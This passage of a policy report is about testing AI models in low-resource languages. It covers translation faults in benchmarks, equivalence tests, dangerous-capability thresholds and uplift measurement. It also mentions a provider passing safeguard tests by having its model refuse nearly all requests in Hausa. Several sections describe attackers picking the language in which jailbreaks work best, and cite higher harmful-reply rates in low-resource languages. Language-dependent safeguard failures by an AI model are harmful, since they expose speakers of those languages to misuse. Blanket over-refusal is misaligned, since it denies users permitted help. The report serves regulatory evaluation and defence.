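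The two explanations predict the same results for every model and every question, so testing more models or adding similar questions cannot distinguish them. In the formula that Zhang and colleagues use, adding 1 to both a language's general difficulty γ and every model's advantage δ in that language leaves every prediction unchanged. The software still produces a value for γ, but the researchers' assumptions determine how much of the result it attributes to the language and how much to the models.

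This also limits the finding about translation quality. The 1 percent concerns only τ, but if all the Javanese translations were somewhat worse than the Italian ones, most of the effect would appear in γ.

| Pattern in the Yoruba results | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| One question is unusually hard for most models | A faulty question, or something that most models don't know in Yoruba |
| One model does much worse than others that match it in English | A weakness of that model, or a fault in how the evaluator ran it |
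| Every question is harder for every model | Impossible to tell from the scores |

### Evidence from outside the score table

A very high score from one model can rule out most faults in a test. On the corrected MGSM, Gemini 2.5 Pro answers 99.2 percent of the Swahili questions correctly, so hardly any of them can be unanswerable. GPT OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gets 81.2 percent on the same questions and 99.6 percent in English, so the model itself must be weaker in Swahili.

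The argument fails if the strong model has memorized the answers. It can also miss errors that don't stop a model from answering correctly. In one German question on MGSM, the translator had changed Tuesday to Thursday, but most models inferred the intended meaning and solved it. It is also little help where every model does badly. The best of the 15 models tested on the Wolof version of MMLU-ProX scored 58.6 percent, so in principle up to 41 percent of the questions could be faulty.

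Another inexpensive check is to have the model translate each question into English before solving it. When Wu and colleagues tried this, DeepSeek-V3.1 gained 21 points on the Yoruba MMLU-ProX. The Yoruba questions were the same both times, so information lost in the test's translation cannot explain most of that gap. Clumsy Yoruba may still have confused the model when it worked directly in the language.

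A regulator could also use questions that hardly depend on language, such as mathematics questions, as anchors. Word problems don't qualify, because Dhar and colleagues found too much DIF on MGSM. On Global MMLU, the share of questions with DIF was highest in science, technology and mathematics (45.1 percent) and lowest in the humanities (23.5 percent). Still, the order of difficulty was more consistent between languages in science and medicine than in other subjects. Science questions may therefore be good for ranking models in a new language, but they are not necessarily good anchors.

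Bare equations and program code are useful as a control. If a model fails them when only the instructions are in Yoruba, the problem is probably the answer format or the token limit. If it solves the equations but fails the same problems written as Yoruba sentences, the sentences may be badly translated or the model may read Yoruba poorly.

Locally written questions avoid translation. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, compared machine-translated versions of MMLU with six locally written tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages, using 29 models. They tested whether the translated score helped predict the local score after accounting for a model's size and command of the language. It helped most when the two tests covered similar material. For Skolprov, a Swedish test with such overlap, the translated score explained another 12.8 percent of the variation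 between models. For SwedishFacts, which tests knowledge about Sweden, it made no significant difference.

Such a comparison can reveal a translation bad enough to change the ranking of models, but not one that takes 10 points off every model, because subtracting the same number from every score leaves the correlation unchanged. A local test may also be harder than the English one, so past exams are the better choice if the exam board has records of how candidates did. The regulator can then compare the model with people who answered the same questions.

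The most direct way to find out whether the Yoruba version is harder is to test bilingual people. One group answers half the questions in English and the other half in Yoruba, and a second group does the reverse, so nobody sees a question twice. With 40 people and 100 questions, the margin of error on the average difference between the versions is about 3 points. The regulator would need far more people to judge individual questions, about 160 for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 70 to 55 percent correct on one question.

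People's results can also be ambiguous. Nigerians study science mostly in English, so a bilingual engineer may do worse on even a perfect Yoruba translation because the technical terms are unfamiliar. The regulator can reduce this problem by recruiting people who teach or work in Yoruba, but they may be hard to find for subjects such as organic chemistry.

Even so, the results can put a limit on how much of the gap is due to the test. Suppose the bilingual group scores 70 percent in English and 64 percent in Yoruba, a drop of 0.27 logits. The model from the start of this section drops from 80 to 63 percent, or 0.85 logits. If the translation caused the group's whole drop, the model would have scored about 69 percent on a fair Yoruba test. If their schooling caused all of it, the model's score stays at 63. Either way, the model is weaker in Yoruba than in English, but the regulator still can't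 tell whether it would pass a 65 percent cutoff on a fair test.

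## Testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards in other languages

Exam scores in Yoruba are only indirect evidence of whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers test for those abilities separately and compare the results with capability thresholds they set themselves. California and the EU rely on these company thresholds, so regulators need to know which languages the companies tested in.

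### Company thresholds and the law

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which it defines in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1:

- **CB-1** concerns known weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
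- **CB-2** concerns new weapons. A model crosses it if it can replace the scarce experts who are now the main bottleneck, so that a well-funded team would no longer need one of a few world-leading specialists.

OpenAI uses graded levels, including "High" and, above it, "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach that level. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

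California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their thresholds. Under the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act, each signatory writes its own safety framework. Anthropic uses one document for both, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which includes the thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. If Anthropic tests for CB-2 only in English, both governments are relying on English results. Companies also revise their thresholds. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on an updated threshold for novel weapons, so a regulator who refers to CB-2 should give the version's date.

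Testing in another language matters in different ways for CB-1 and CB-2. Anthropic finds it hard to tell whether its recent models cross CB-1, so it treats them as if they do. A low score in Telugu would not change that, so the remaining question is whether the safeguards work in Telugu. For CB-2, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, does not cross the threshold. It reached the same decision about Mythos 5.2 in November, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. A test in another language could undermine either decision if the model did better in that language than in English.

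### Languages in the published tests

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, with three kinds of automated tests for CB-1 and two for CB-2. It does not name a language for any of them, so it probably used English.

The language hardly matters for some of these tests. In one CB-2 test, the model receives RNA sequences with measured scores, predicts the scores of other sequences and designs new ones. The sequences and the program code would be the same if the instructions were in Telugu. Virology questions and long planning tasks are more likely to depend on the language, so a regulator with a small budget should start with those.

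The effect of a language gap would also depend on the test. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on a set of virology questions with images, where experts averaged 0.221, so its score could drop by 0.36 in another language and still be above the experts' average. On one of the long virology tasks, it scored 0.802, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. A drop of 0.003 would bring it below that threshold.

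Anthropic names the seven languages in its test of harmful requests, which covers 16 policy areas: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. All seven are in the two classes with the most data in the scheme by Joshi and colleagues. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to every conversation), Opus 5 gave harmless replies to 96.34 percent of the requests.

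Like the Global MMLU averages, that percentage could hide a weak result in one language. If each language had the same number of requests and six of them scored 97.5 percent, the seventh could score as low as 89.4 percent, and harmful replies would be more than four times as common in that language as in the others. The figure also gives no information about Yoruba or Telugu.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's resistance to jailbreaks with prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. It did not specify the languages of the prompts in its description of the tests.

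Public benchmarks provide little evidence about dangerous capabilities, or safeguards against them, in other languages. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 languages, and many concentrate on harms such as hate speech, toxicity and child safety. Few cover weapons or advanced cyberattacks.

### The case for testing capability in English

Someone able to carry out a serious attack can also use translation software. If a model performs best in English, they can translate their questions into English and the answers back, and so get nearly everything the model can offer. The model would then score lower on a test in Yoruba than on the English one, and a regulator would learn nothing new about its maximum capability.

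This argument is strongest for CB-2, because a well-funded team can hire people who read English. The weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold also have little to do with language, so switching to Russian is unlikely to fix them. Anthropic lists weak new ideas, poor strategic judgment, poor technical calibration and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

The argument also applies to many cyberattacks. An agent that searches software for flaws works mostly with program code, and the user may write only a few sentences of instructions. If the agent interprets them correctly, the user's language should make little difference to what the agent can do.

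Translation is less reliable for CB-1, where the user may have only basic training and could miss an error that an expert would notice. But missed errors would make the model less useful in Yoruba than in English, so the English test would still give the upper limit on how much the model can help.

Testing in English alone is enough only if a model always does best in English, and this assumption is weak. When Anthropic tests several versions of a model from different stages of training, it reports the highest score as an estimate of the model's maximum capability. By the same reasoning, it should report the highest score across languages.

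### Knowledge that sits in other languages

The Frontier Model Forum says that some technical knowledge is available mainly in languages other than English, so a test in English may understate what a model can produce. For example, a model that learned a fact from Russian text may be more likely to produce it when the question is in Russian.

The Forum's brief reports no measurements of this effect for weapons or cyberattacks. The closest evidence comes from INCLUDE-2.0, where the strongest models did better on local exams in the original languages than in English translation. Translation errors could have contributed to that gap, and many of the questions concern local customs or rules. The result makes the Forum's concern plausible but does not show that a model knows more about pathogens in Russian than in English.

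The concern is also weaker for the languages with the least text. Chinese, Russian and Japanese have large scientific literatures, while little technical writing exists in Wolof. A regulator looking for hidden knowledge should therefore test in the languages with the most scientific publications on the subject, even if few people in the regulator's country speak them.

Harmless questions could test whether a model answers better in the language in which a subject is mostly documented. Specialists might write 300 questions about crop diseases or industrial standards that are documented mostly in Japanese, then carefully translate them into English. If a model does much better in Japanese, the regulator has a reason to ask the developer for a confidential test on dangerous subjects. If the scores are equal, testing dangerous capabilities in English is probably adequate for Japanese.

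Refusals can distort such a comparison on dangerous subjects. In testing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that refusals lowered scores in the expert exercises and the automated CB-1 tests, so it took several results from an earlier "helpful-only" version that had not been trained to refuse. Suppose the released model refuses 30 of 100 questions in English and 10 in Japanese, and answers 80 percent of the rest correctly in both languages. It would score 56 percent in English and 72 percent in Japanese, even though it is equally capable in both. A regulator needs results from a helpful-only version in both languages, and only the developer can provide them.

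### Testing safeguards where they are weakest

An attacker who can translate prompts can also choose the language in which a model's safeguards work worst. A regulator should therefore judge safeguards by the language in which they are weakest, even though it should judge capability by the model's best language.

Researchers have found that safeguards are uneven across languages. The Frontier Model Forum says this is partly because developers rarely do safety training outside English, and when they do, they cover only a few languages with plenty of text. The joint testing exercise found this unevenness mainly with jailbreaks. Some of the models that Zhang and colleagues studied were least safe in English. Regulators therefore have to test safeguards rather than assume they are weakest in the language with the least text.

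A regulator could count a request as safely handled only if the model handles it safely in every language tested. OpenAI uses a similar rule in one of its jailbreak tests, where an automated attacker makes many attempts and GPT-6 Astra passes only if it never gives unsafe help.

Counting a request as failed if it gets a harmful reply in any language could change the result considerably. Opus 5's average of 96.34 percent means that 3.66 percent of its replies were harmful. If Anthropic used the same requests in all seven languages, the share that failed in at least one language would be 3.66 percent if the model failed on the same requests each time, and about 26 percent (7 × 3.66) if it failed on different requests in each language. The published average would be the same in both cases.

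A failure to refuse is not always dangerous, because the answer may be too garbled to use. The Forum wants evaluators to distinguish real help for an attacker from a mere breakdown in safety training. Graders therefore need to record separately whether the model refused and whether its answer would have been useful.

### The model and the product

A commercial AI service usually combines the model with other components, which may include a system prompt, filters that check requests and replies, and monitoring. The Frontier Model Forum points out that when safety drops in another language, the cause could be the model, the filters or both. It recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, so that the developer knows what to fix.

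The invented example below uses 1,000 harmful requests in each language.

| | English | Telugu |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that the model answers | 100 | 200 |
| Share of those answers that the filter misses | 5% | 40% |
| Harmful answers that reach the user | 5 | 80 |

Tested alone, the model would appear twice as risky in Telugu as in English, but the finished product is 16 times as risky in Telugu. If the developer made the model as cautious in Telugu as in English, 40 harmful answers would still get through. Making the filter as effective in Telugu as in English would cut the number to 10, so the developer should start with the filter.

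Published results differ between configurations. Opus 5's replies were harmless 96.34 percent of the time without a system prompt and 98.54 percent of the time in Anthropic's own app, so the rate of harmful replies was 60 percent lower in the app. The system prompt may not explain the whole difference, because the app always lets the model reason before answering, while the first figure also includes runs without reasoning. Both tests left out the real-time checks and monitoring that Anthropic adds in production, so the complete product might do better still.

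The difference between model and product also affects capability tests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes both as the same underlying model, with strong safeguards on Fable. In most Claude applications, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Claude Opus 5 answers queries that the biology safeguards flag, and Claude Opus 4.8 answers those that the cybersecurity safeguards flag. A regulator who tests Fable 5.2 on biology through the app may therefore be grading answers from Opus 5. If the safeguards flag fewer questions in Telugu than in English, Fable 5.2 would answer more of the Telugu questions itself, and the app could score higher in Telugu even if the underlying model is weaker in that language.

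### Uplift and its baseline

A correct answer about a dangerous subject matters little if the user could have found it in a library. Uplift is how much a model helps a person do a task beyond what they could do without it:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it.

The Frontier Model Forum wants evaluators to measure uplift for weapons and advanced cyberattacks, not just whether the model follows its developer's policies. Uplift is the increase over a baseline, which is a person's success rate without the model. The baseline should account for the information, expertise, time and tools the person would otherwise have. The Forum recommends building a baseline for each language from web searches and reference works in that language.

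The same answer could score differently depending on what reference material exists in the user's language. In tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had experts rate uplift from 0 to 4, where 0 means the model adds nothing useful to textbooks or a simple web search. An explanation that appears in every English textbook would get a 0. If no Telugu textbook covers the subject, the same explanation might deserve a 2 for someone who reads only Telugu.

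But a Telugu speaker can translate English web pages too, so a baseline limited to Telugu sources may exaggerate the uplift. Suppose a regulator asks volunteers to plan a harmless laboratory procedure, with these invented results:

| Group | Without the model | With the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| English readers | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| Telugu readers, Telugu sources only | 15% | 45% | 30 points |
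| Telugu readers with translation software | 35% | 45% | 10 points |

Fewer people succeed with the model in Telugu than in English. Yet its uplift is three times as large as in English if the volunteers may use only Telugu sources, and the same as in English if they can translate. The regulator should report both baselines, but the one with translation is better for judging a determined attacker, who would use every available tool.

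Detecting smaller differences takes more volunteers. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 35 to 45 percent, the regulator would need about 370 volunteers in each group, compared with about 33 for a rise from 15 to 45 percent. Trials of this size are expensive even in English, and Anthropic ran none for Opus 5 because it judged that the model did not advance the frontier.

Expert ratings need fewer people but vary widely. For Mythos 5.1, two chemistry experts rated the uplift as comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, while a third rated it 0. With that much disagreement, a regulator could not tell from the ratings of three English-speaking and three Telugu-speaking experts whether uplift differs between the languages. It would be better to have the same bilingual experts rate answers in both languages.

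Evaluators can also estimate how long the work would have taken without the model. In an exercise with Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' plans without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to passages thezvi quotes from Anthropic's system card. These estimates depend on what the graders assume a person could find unaided, so they may not apply to someone working in Telugu.

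How dangerous an answer is depends on where it is used as well as on its language. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a country with weak controls on access to biological materials, where an answer that seems low-risk elsewhere could be a real help to an attacker. A regulator in such a country may need a stricter standard than the developer's. But most of the evidence on cultural differences concerns other harms, such as stereotyping. In a challenge that Singapore's media regulator organized, more than 350 people from nine Asian countries got models to produce over 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages. The Forum accepts that researchers have more to learn about how culture affects weapons and cyber risks.

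### Experts, secrecy and export controls

The Frontier Model Forum considers fluency necessary but not sufficient for tests of this kind, and recommends that native speakers and subject experts design and grade them together. It lists more training for people who know both the language and the subject as a priority, which suggests that developers have trouble finding them.

Test questions have to stay secret because they may contain details that would help an attacker. Each added language makes this harder because more people see the questions. If each one requires two translators, two reviewers and three graders, five added languages bring in 35 more people. Evaluators should use only translation and annotation services that have passed a security check.

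Export controls may prevent some of these people from seeing the questions. The Forum names two sets of American rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations for military technology and the Export Administration Regulations for goods and knowledge with both civilian and military uses. Under rules like these, showing controlled technical data to a foreigner can count as an export, so an American developer might need a license before a Senegalese virologist could check a Wolof translation. Other countries have similar laws. Lawyers therefore have to review the material before the translators start.

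A regulator could avoid sending questions abroad by having local experts write new ones, though its own country's export rules might then apply. Scores on the new questions would not be comparable with English scores, but they could still show whether the model gives dangerous help in the language, which may be enough for testing safeguards.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find bad translations or unfair grading. To address this, the Forum recommends publishing a datasheet that describes the threat, the baseline, the cultural assumptions and the handling rules, along with overall results but not the questions. It also wants results broken down by language, dialect or script where relevant, type of harm, method of testing and disagreement between graders. Anthropic, a member of the Forum, published its pooled result for Opus 5 17 days after the brief, which was too soon to expect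 a change, so future system cards will better show whether members follow the advice.

The Forum sees government AI safety institutes as natural partners, since they can bring local experts together and provide secure facilities. It also wants institutes and companies to share restricted-access testing infrastructure. A country without an institute would have to rely on another country's, and that country's export rules could limit what local experts may see.

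In the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, signed in February 2026, developers recognized the need for stronger multilingual capabilities and for evaluations in under-represented languages and cultural contexts, according to the Forum. This promise is general, so a developer could act on it by improving its tests of everyday usefulness in Hindi while still testing for dangerous biological knowledge only in English. A regulator who wants tests for dangerous capabilities in other languages should explicitly ask for them and specify the language, the threshold and whether the developer must test the model, the product or both.

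## Deciding whether the threshold holds and what to change

Before asking for a test in another language, a regulator should decide what result would count as a problem. A model will almost never get exactly the same score in English and Telugu, but the gap matters for a threshold only if it is large enough to put the model on the other side of it.

### Choosing the largest acceptable gap

Suppose the cutoff is 65 percent and the regulator will accept a gap of up to 5 points in either direction. If tests establish that the gap is smaller than that, a model that scores at least 70 percent in English should also pass in Telugu, and one that scores 60 percent or less should fail in both. Models that score between 60 and 70 percent in English need to be tested in Telugu, because even an acceptable gap could change their classification.

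A larger margin is easier to meet but leaves more models within it. Of the 15 models in the main MMLU-ProX comparison, three score between 60 and 70 percent in English, while nine score between 55 and 75. With a 10-point margin, the regulator could rely on the English score for only the other six.

The regulator has to set the margin before seeing any results, or it could pick one that gives the answer it wants. It should also decide beforehand which languages and models to test, and whether to measure direct capability (everything in the language) or reachable capability (the best ordinary route, including translation).

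### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary significance test checks for evidence of a difference. If it finds none, the scores may be close, or there may have been too few questions to detect a gap. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) explains that an equivalence test shifts the burden of proof. It assumes that the gap is at least as large as the margin, and the data have to rule this out.

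The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST). The regulator calculates a 90 percent confidence interval for the gap and checks that all of it lies within the margin. The interval is 90 percent rather than the usual 95 because each of the two tests allows a 5 percent chance of error. In *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), which studies AI mathematics tutors, two setups differed by 2.1 points, with an interval from −2.0 to 6.2. They count as equivalent with a margin of 10 points but not 5, although an ordinary test would have found no significant difference between them.

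One side of the test rules out a Telugu score far below the English score, which supports Claim A (a model above the threshold is also powerful in the low-resource language). The other side rules out a Telugu score far above it, which supports Claim B (a model below the threshold is not powerful in any language), but only for the models and languages tested.

*NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare English and Korean. It set a margin of 10 points in advance and tested 12 models on eight types of logic puzzle. The gaps ranged from −2.7 to 5.0 points, all within the margin. On three puzzle types with identical puzzles in both languages, an ordinary significance test found differences for four models, but none exceeded 4.8 points, so they were too small to matter under the 10-point margin.

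Korean has far more digital text than Telugu, so the result is weak evidence about low-resource languages. The result also depends on the task. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 5.7 percent on ciphers adapted to Korean script, compared with 74.3 percent on the English ciphers. A regulator who finds equivalence on one kind of task shouldn't assume it for another.

### Sampling error and paired questions

At a score of p on n questions, the 95 percent margin of error is

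1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

MMLU-ProX Lite has 658 questions and the full version has 11,829, but Xuan and colleagues set aside 70 in each for prompt examples. For a score of 65 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is 3.9 points with the 588 remaining questions in Lite and 0.9 points with the 11,759 in the full version.

A gap combines the errors of two scores. If the regulator treated the English and Telugu results as separate samples of 588 questions, the margin of error on the gap would be about 5.5 points. But the questions are the same in both languages, and a model that gets one right in English usually gets it right in Telugu too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions, which also works for one model in two languages:

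SE(gap) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂).

SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores, and r is the question-by-question correlation between the two sets of results. If the standard errors are equal and r is 0.5, pairing is as good as doubling the number of questions.

These invented results are for one model on 588 questions:

| | Right in Telugu | Wrong in Telugu |
|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 388 | 44 |
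| Wrong in English | 32 | 124 |

The model scores 73.5 percent in English and 71.4 percent in Telugu, a gap of 2.0 points. If the results are treated as separate samples, the 90 percent interval for the gap runs from −2.2 to 6.3 points, which extends beyond the 5-point margin. Pairing the results by question gives an interval from −0.4 to 4.5 points, which is within the margin. Pairing narrowed the interval about as much as tripling the number of questions would have.

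A paired test with 588 questions would have about a 65 percent chance of confirming equivalence if the true gap were 2 points. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take about 900 questions. Narrower margins require more questions. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) applies a 2-point margin to a set of 1,037 law-school admission questions but not to an official 77-question test, which is too short for that margin.

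Small tests in low-resource languages can be especially noisy. In *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions* (2026), scores on an Igbo test of everyday reasoning moved by up to 16 points between successive snapshots of a model in training, compared with about 1 point for German tests. The models were small, but a regulator should run a pilot in the language before deciding how many questions to use.

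Pooling several languages adds less evidence than it seems to. The 2,500 questions in MGSM are 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Miller calculated a standard error of 0.86 points when treating the questions as independent and 1.62 when accounting for the shared problems.

### What each result means

An equivalence test accounts only for random error. If a bad translation makes every Telugu question harder, adding questions will only give a more precise estimate of a gap that the translation has distorted. The regulator therefore has to combine the test with the checks on translation, grading and token limits.

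| Result | Meaning for the claims | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap within the margin, sound test | Claim A holds for this language and kind of task. Claim B survives for the models tested. | Keep using English scores |
| No gap, but the test is saturated, leaked or leniently graded | Undecided | Use harder, new questions and human grades |
| Model passes in English but fails in the language, sound test | Claim A fails | Keep the model's duties and publish the lower score |
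| Model fails in English but passes in the language, sound test | Claim B fails | Classify the model as powerful if the law allows it |
| Gap caused by faulty questions, grading or settings | Undecided | Repair the test and run it again |
| Interval crosses the margin, or the cause of the gap is unclear | Undecided | Add questions, or test bilingual people |
| Safeguards work about as well as in English | Claim C holds for the requests and product tested | Test again after major changes |
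| Safeguards work worse, and the harmful answers are useful | Claim C fails | Require a fix |
| Safeguards work worse, but the harmful answers are useless | Claim C fails, with limited harm for now | Require a fix, and test again when the model improves |

For Claim C (safeguards adequate in English are adequate in the language), a margin in percentage points can mislead. If 1 percent of replies are harmful in English and 4 percent are harmful in the other language, the gap is only 3 points, but the rate is four times as high. The regulator should set both a maximum rate for every language and a maximum ratio to the English rate.

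If Claim A fails, that is rarely a reason to remove a developer's duties for a model. If a low score in Wolof exempted the model, the developer could avoid those duties by neglecting the language.

### Classifying a model by its best language

The regulator could instead count a model as powerful if it meets the threshold in at least one language. This would cover the imaginary Hyderabad model, which is powerful only in Telugu, and no provider could avoid regulation because its model is weak in Yoruba.

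Someone would have to test each model in many languages to find its best one, though, and picking the highest of many scores produces false alarms. Suppose a model's true score is 62 percent in each of 20 languages. If the errors were independent, its highest score on 588 questions would reach 65 percent about three times in four. The errors in translated tests are related, so the real chance would be lower, but the regulator should still confirm the highest score on new questions.

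The rule could also discourage companies from building excellent models for one language. Vanschoren (2025) warns in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* that classifying models too broadly may burden smaller companies in particular. A revenue test like California's would protect the Hyderabad company, but it would also exempt the model the rule was meant to cover.

### Requiring scores by language

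A less drastic change is to keep the English threshold and require providers to report how their models perform in other languages. In *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*, Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange (2024) propose this for the 24 official EU languages and for models with systemic risk. They would not set minimum scores at first, because no multilingual benchmark is authoritative enough. They expect customers to compare the results and developers to compete on them, and suggest that stricter rules could follow, as happened with emissions reporting.

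Translating 600 questions into 23 languages at $2 per translated question would cost $27,600, plus the cost of review. That is a small sum for a frontier developer. A fixed list of languages also gives providers no reason to drop one. But a provider that can choose the test may choose an easy one, so the regulator should specify which test to use.

A regulator in Dakar would learn nothing about Wolof from the EU list. The reports would also leave out the small, cheap models that many schools can afford. On *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, which tests models' knowledge of how to teach children to read, frontier models score above 90 percent in both English and Swahili. The two best models with under 10 billion parameters score 91.7 and 73.0 percent in English but 51.9 and 40.7 percent in Swahili.

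More scores are useful only if the tests measure something relevant to the law. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used language models to sort 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks by the risks listed in the EU's Code of Practice. On average, 61.6 percent of the relevant questions concerned false statements and 31.2 percent concerned unreliable performance. None covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI research. They conclude that public benchmarks alone are not enough to show compliance. Their study isn't about language and leaves out developers' confidential tests, but translating these six benchmarks into Maltese would leave the same gaps.

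### Duties for supported languages

California and New York already require developers to list the languages a model supports. A law could attach duties to that list, such as minimum scores or safeguard tests. The company would then pay for tests in the languages it uses to sell its product. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* that if a company markets a system as multilingual, regulators and users should hold it to its safety claims in every language.

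A provider could avoid the duty by taking Yoruba off its list of supported languages while the model still answers in Yoruba. Users would then face the same risk without the protection. If the law also made the provider block unlisted languages, they would lose the service as well. Kanepajs and colleagues knew of no model that had been blocked entirely in a language, but at the time no law gave providers this reason to block one. A better rule would count a language as supported once a set number of people use the model in it, whether or not the provider lists it.

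### Counting users

Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) define a model's reach as the number of people who interact directly with it, and explain how to count them in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Joint Research Centre. Each month, companies that offer a model would report how many users sent it more than a set number of requests, through an app or through their own software. The regulator would add up the reports for each model.

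The proposal has two thresholds. Companies would have to report once they had perhaps a few thousand users, and a model's reach would count toward its classification only once it had millions. The proposal does not use surveys, because few people know which version of a model they are using. The main risk it addresses is bias, which can influence society through ordinary use even if the model is far from the frontier.

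The study has no breakdown by language. Adding one would require providers to detect the language of conversations, but Röttger and colleagues assume that their content is unknown. Many people also mix languages in one message.

Weighting the average score by number of users would hide poor results in languages with few users. If 95 percent of users write in languages where a model scores 90 percent and 5 percent write in Yoruba, where it scores 55, the average is still 88 percent. A separate test for every language with at least, say, 100,000 users would be better. Even then, a model may have few Yoruba users because it works badly in Yoruba, so a provider could avoid the test by leaving the model weak in that language. The regulator should therefore also require tests in some languages that have many speakers but few users of the model.

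### Requiring safeguard tests by language

An attacker can use any language, so the number of people who use a language doesn't show whether safeguards need testing in it. Kanepajs and colleagues want providers to report weaknesses to jailbreaks in all natural languages. They gave five models from 2024 100 harmful prompts in each official EU language. GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 complied significantly more often in languages with less web text, while the other three models showed no significant relationship. The researchers translated the prompts with Google Translate, and some translations were faulty. Of the 19 Latvian prompts that models accepted as written, 2 had become harmless in translation.

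Nobody can test every language, and people can also mix them. A regulator could draw several languages at random after the provider submits a model, so that the provider has to prepare for every language. Lucas and colleagues suggest 20 to 25 languages, with at least two from each of the six classes into which Joshi and colleagues sorted languages by how much data is available.

*African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) offers another way to choose which languages to test. The researchers, all affiliated with Masakhane, rank languages by available text, model performance, number of speakers and national AI policy. They place 58 languages in their three higher categories of readiness and nearly all the rest of Africa's 2,000 or more in the lowest. The ranking helps show where a good test is feasible now. But it favors languages in which models already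 do well, so a regulator who followed it strictly might never test the languages with the weakest safeguards.

A provider could pass a safeguard test by making the model refuse almost everything in Hausa. Lucas and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the rate of successful attacks alongside the rate at which the model refuses legitimate requests. They also want speakers to help decide what counts as harmful, since an ethnic slur may be unknown outside one region. Their most striking figure comes from a 2024 study of GPT-4, in which harmful replies rose from 1 percent in English to 35 percent in low-resource languages. They call for others to replicate this result.

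### Whether the tests are worth the burden

The best argument against testing in low-resource languages is that a capable attacker can translate, so these tests may add little to an English test of dangerous capabilities. Regulators also have limited staff, and Röttger and colleagues warn that monitoring reach as well as capability could strain them and draw attention away from frontier risks.

In response to concern about the effect on companies, Kanepajs and colleagues say that only the largest models would be covered and that providers would only have to report results. They think the benefits could exceed the costs many times over, but they have no full cost estimate and acknowledge that one is needed. Their own trial cost $134.54 in model fees, which leaves out most of the human work a reliable test requires.

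Vanschoren would limit the burden by reserving expensive safety tests for models that pass a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk uses. This makes sense for most models, but if the capability test is in English, the Hyderabad model might never reach the safety tests.

In an opinion piece for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), the former Swiss diplomat Christian Schlaepfer wants governments to invest in multilingual models and use public contracts to make developers do the same. He does not ask for language-specific thresholds. Investment could reduce the gap, which testing alone cannot do, but a government still needs test scores to know whether the investment worked.

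The argument about burden is much weaker for safeguards than for capability, because an English safeguard test can miss the weakness an attacker would use. A regulator with little money should therefore start with safeguard tests, then require scores in the most widely used languages. It can limit the search for a model's best language to cases where it has a specific reason for suspicion, such as a high score on a public Telugu leaderboard.

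### Who can order and run the tests

The European Commission has the clearest powers. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests. Under Articles 91 and 92, the Commission can request documents, obtain access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It could therefore have experts test a model in Maltese. If a model is below the compute threshold, the Commission might have to designate it as having systemic risk before investigating that risk.

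Kanepajs and colleagues also argue from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibits discrimination based on language. The charter binds EU institutions, and governments when they apply EU law, so it is a better basis for arguing how the Commission should use its powers than for arguing that companies have a direct duty.

California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure and gives no agency a general power to make developers test their models in Yoruba. Regulators in countries without an AI law have even less authority over foreign developers. These regulators can still test open-weight models without permission and pay for access to many closed ones. A health ministry can also refuse to buy a system until the supplier provides test results in Wolof and lets independent graders check them.

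No single organization is likely to have all the skills needed. For the EU, Kanepajs and colleagues propose putting the AI Office's compliance unit in charge of enforcement, with advice from its safety unit, and giving outside auditors more access than ordinary users have. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend that a multidisciplinary expert group oversee the choice of benchmarks. This group could include speakers of the languages concerned. AI safety institutes could run the tests on dangerous subjects, while universities and groups such as Masakhane could write and grade the other tests.
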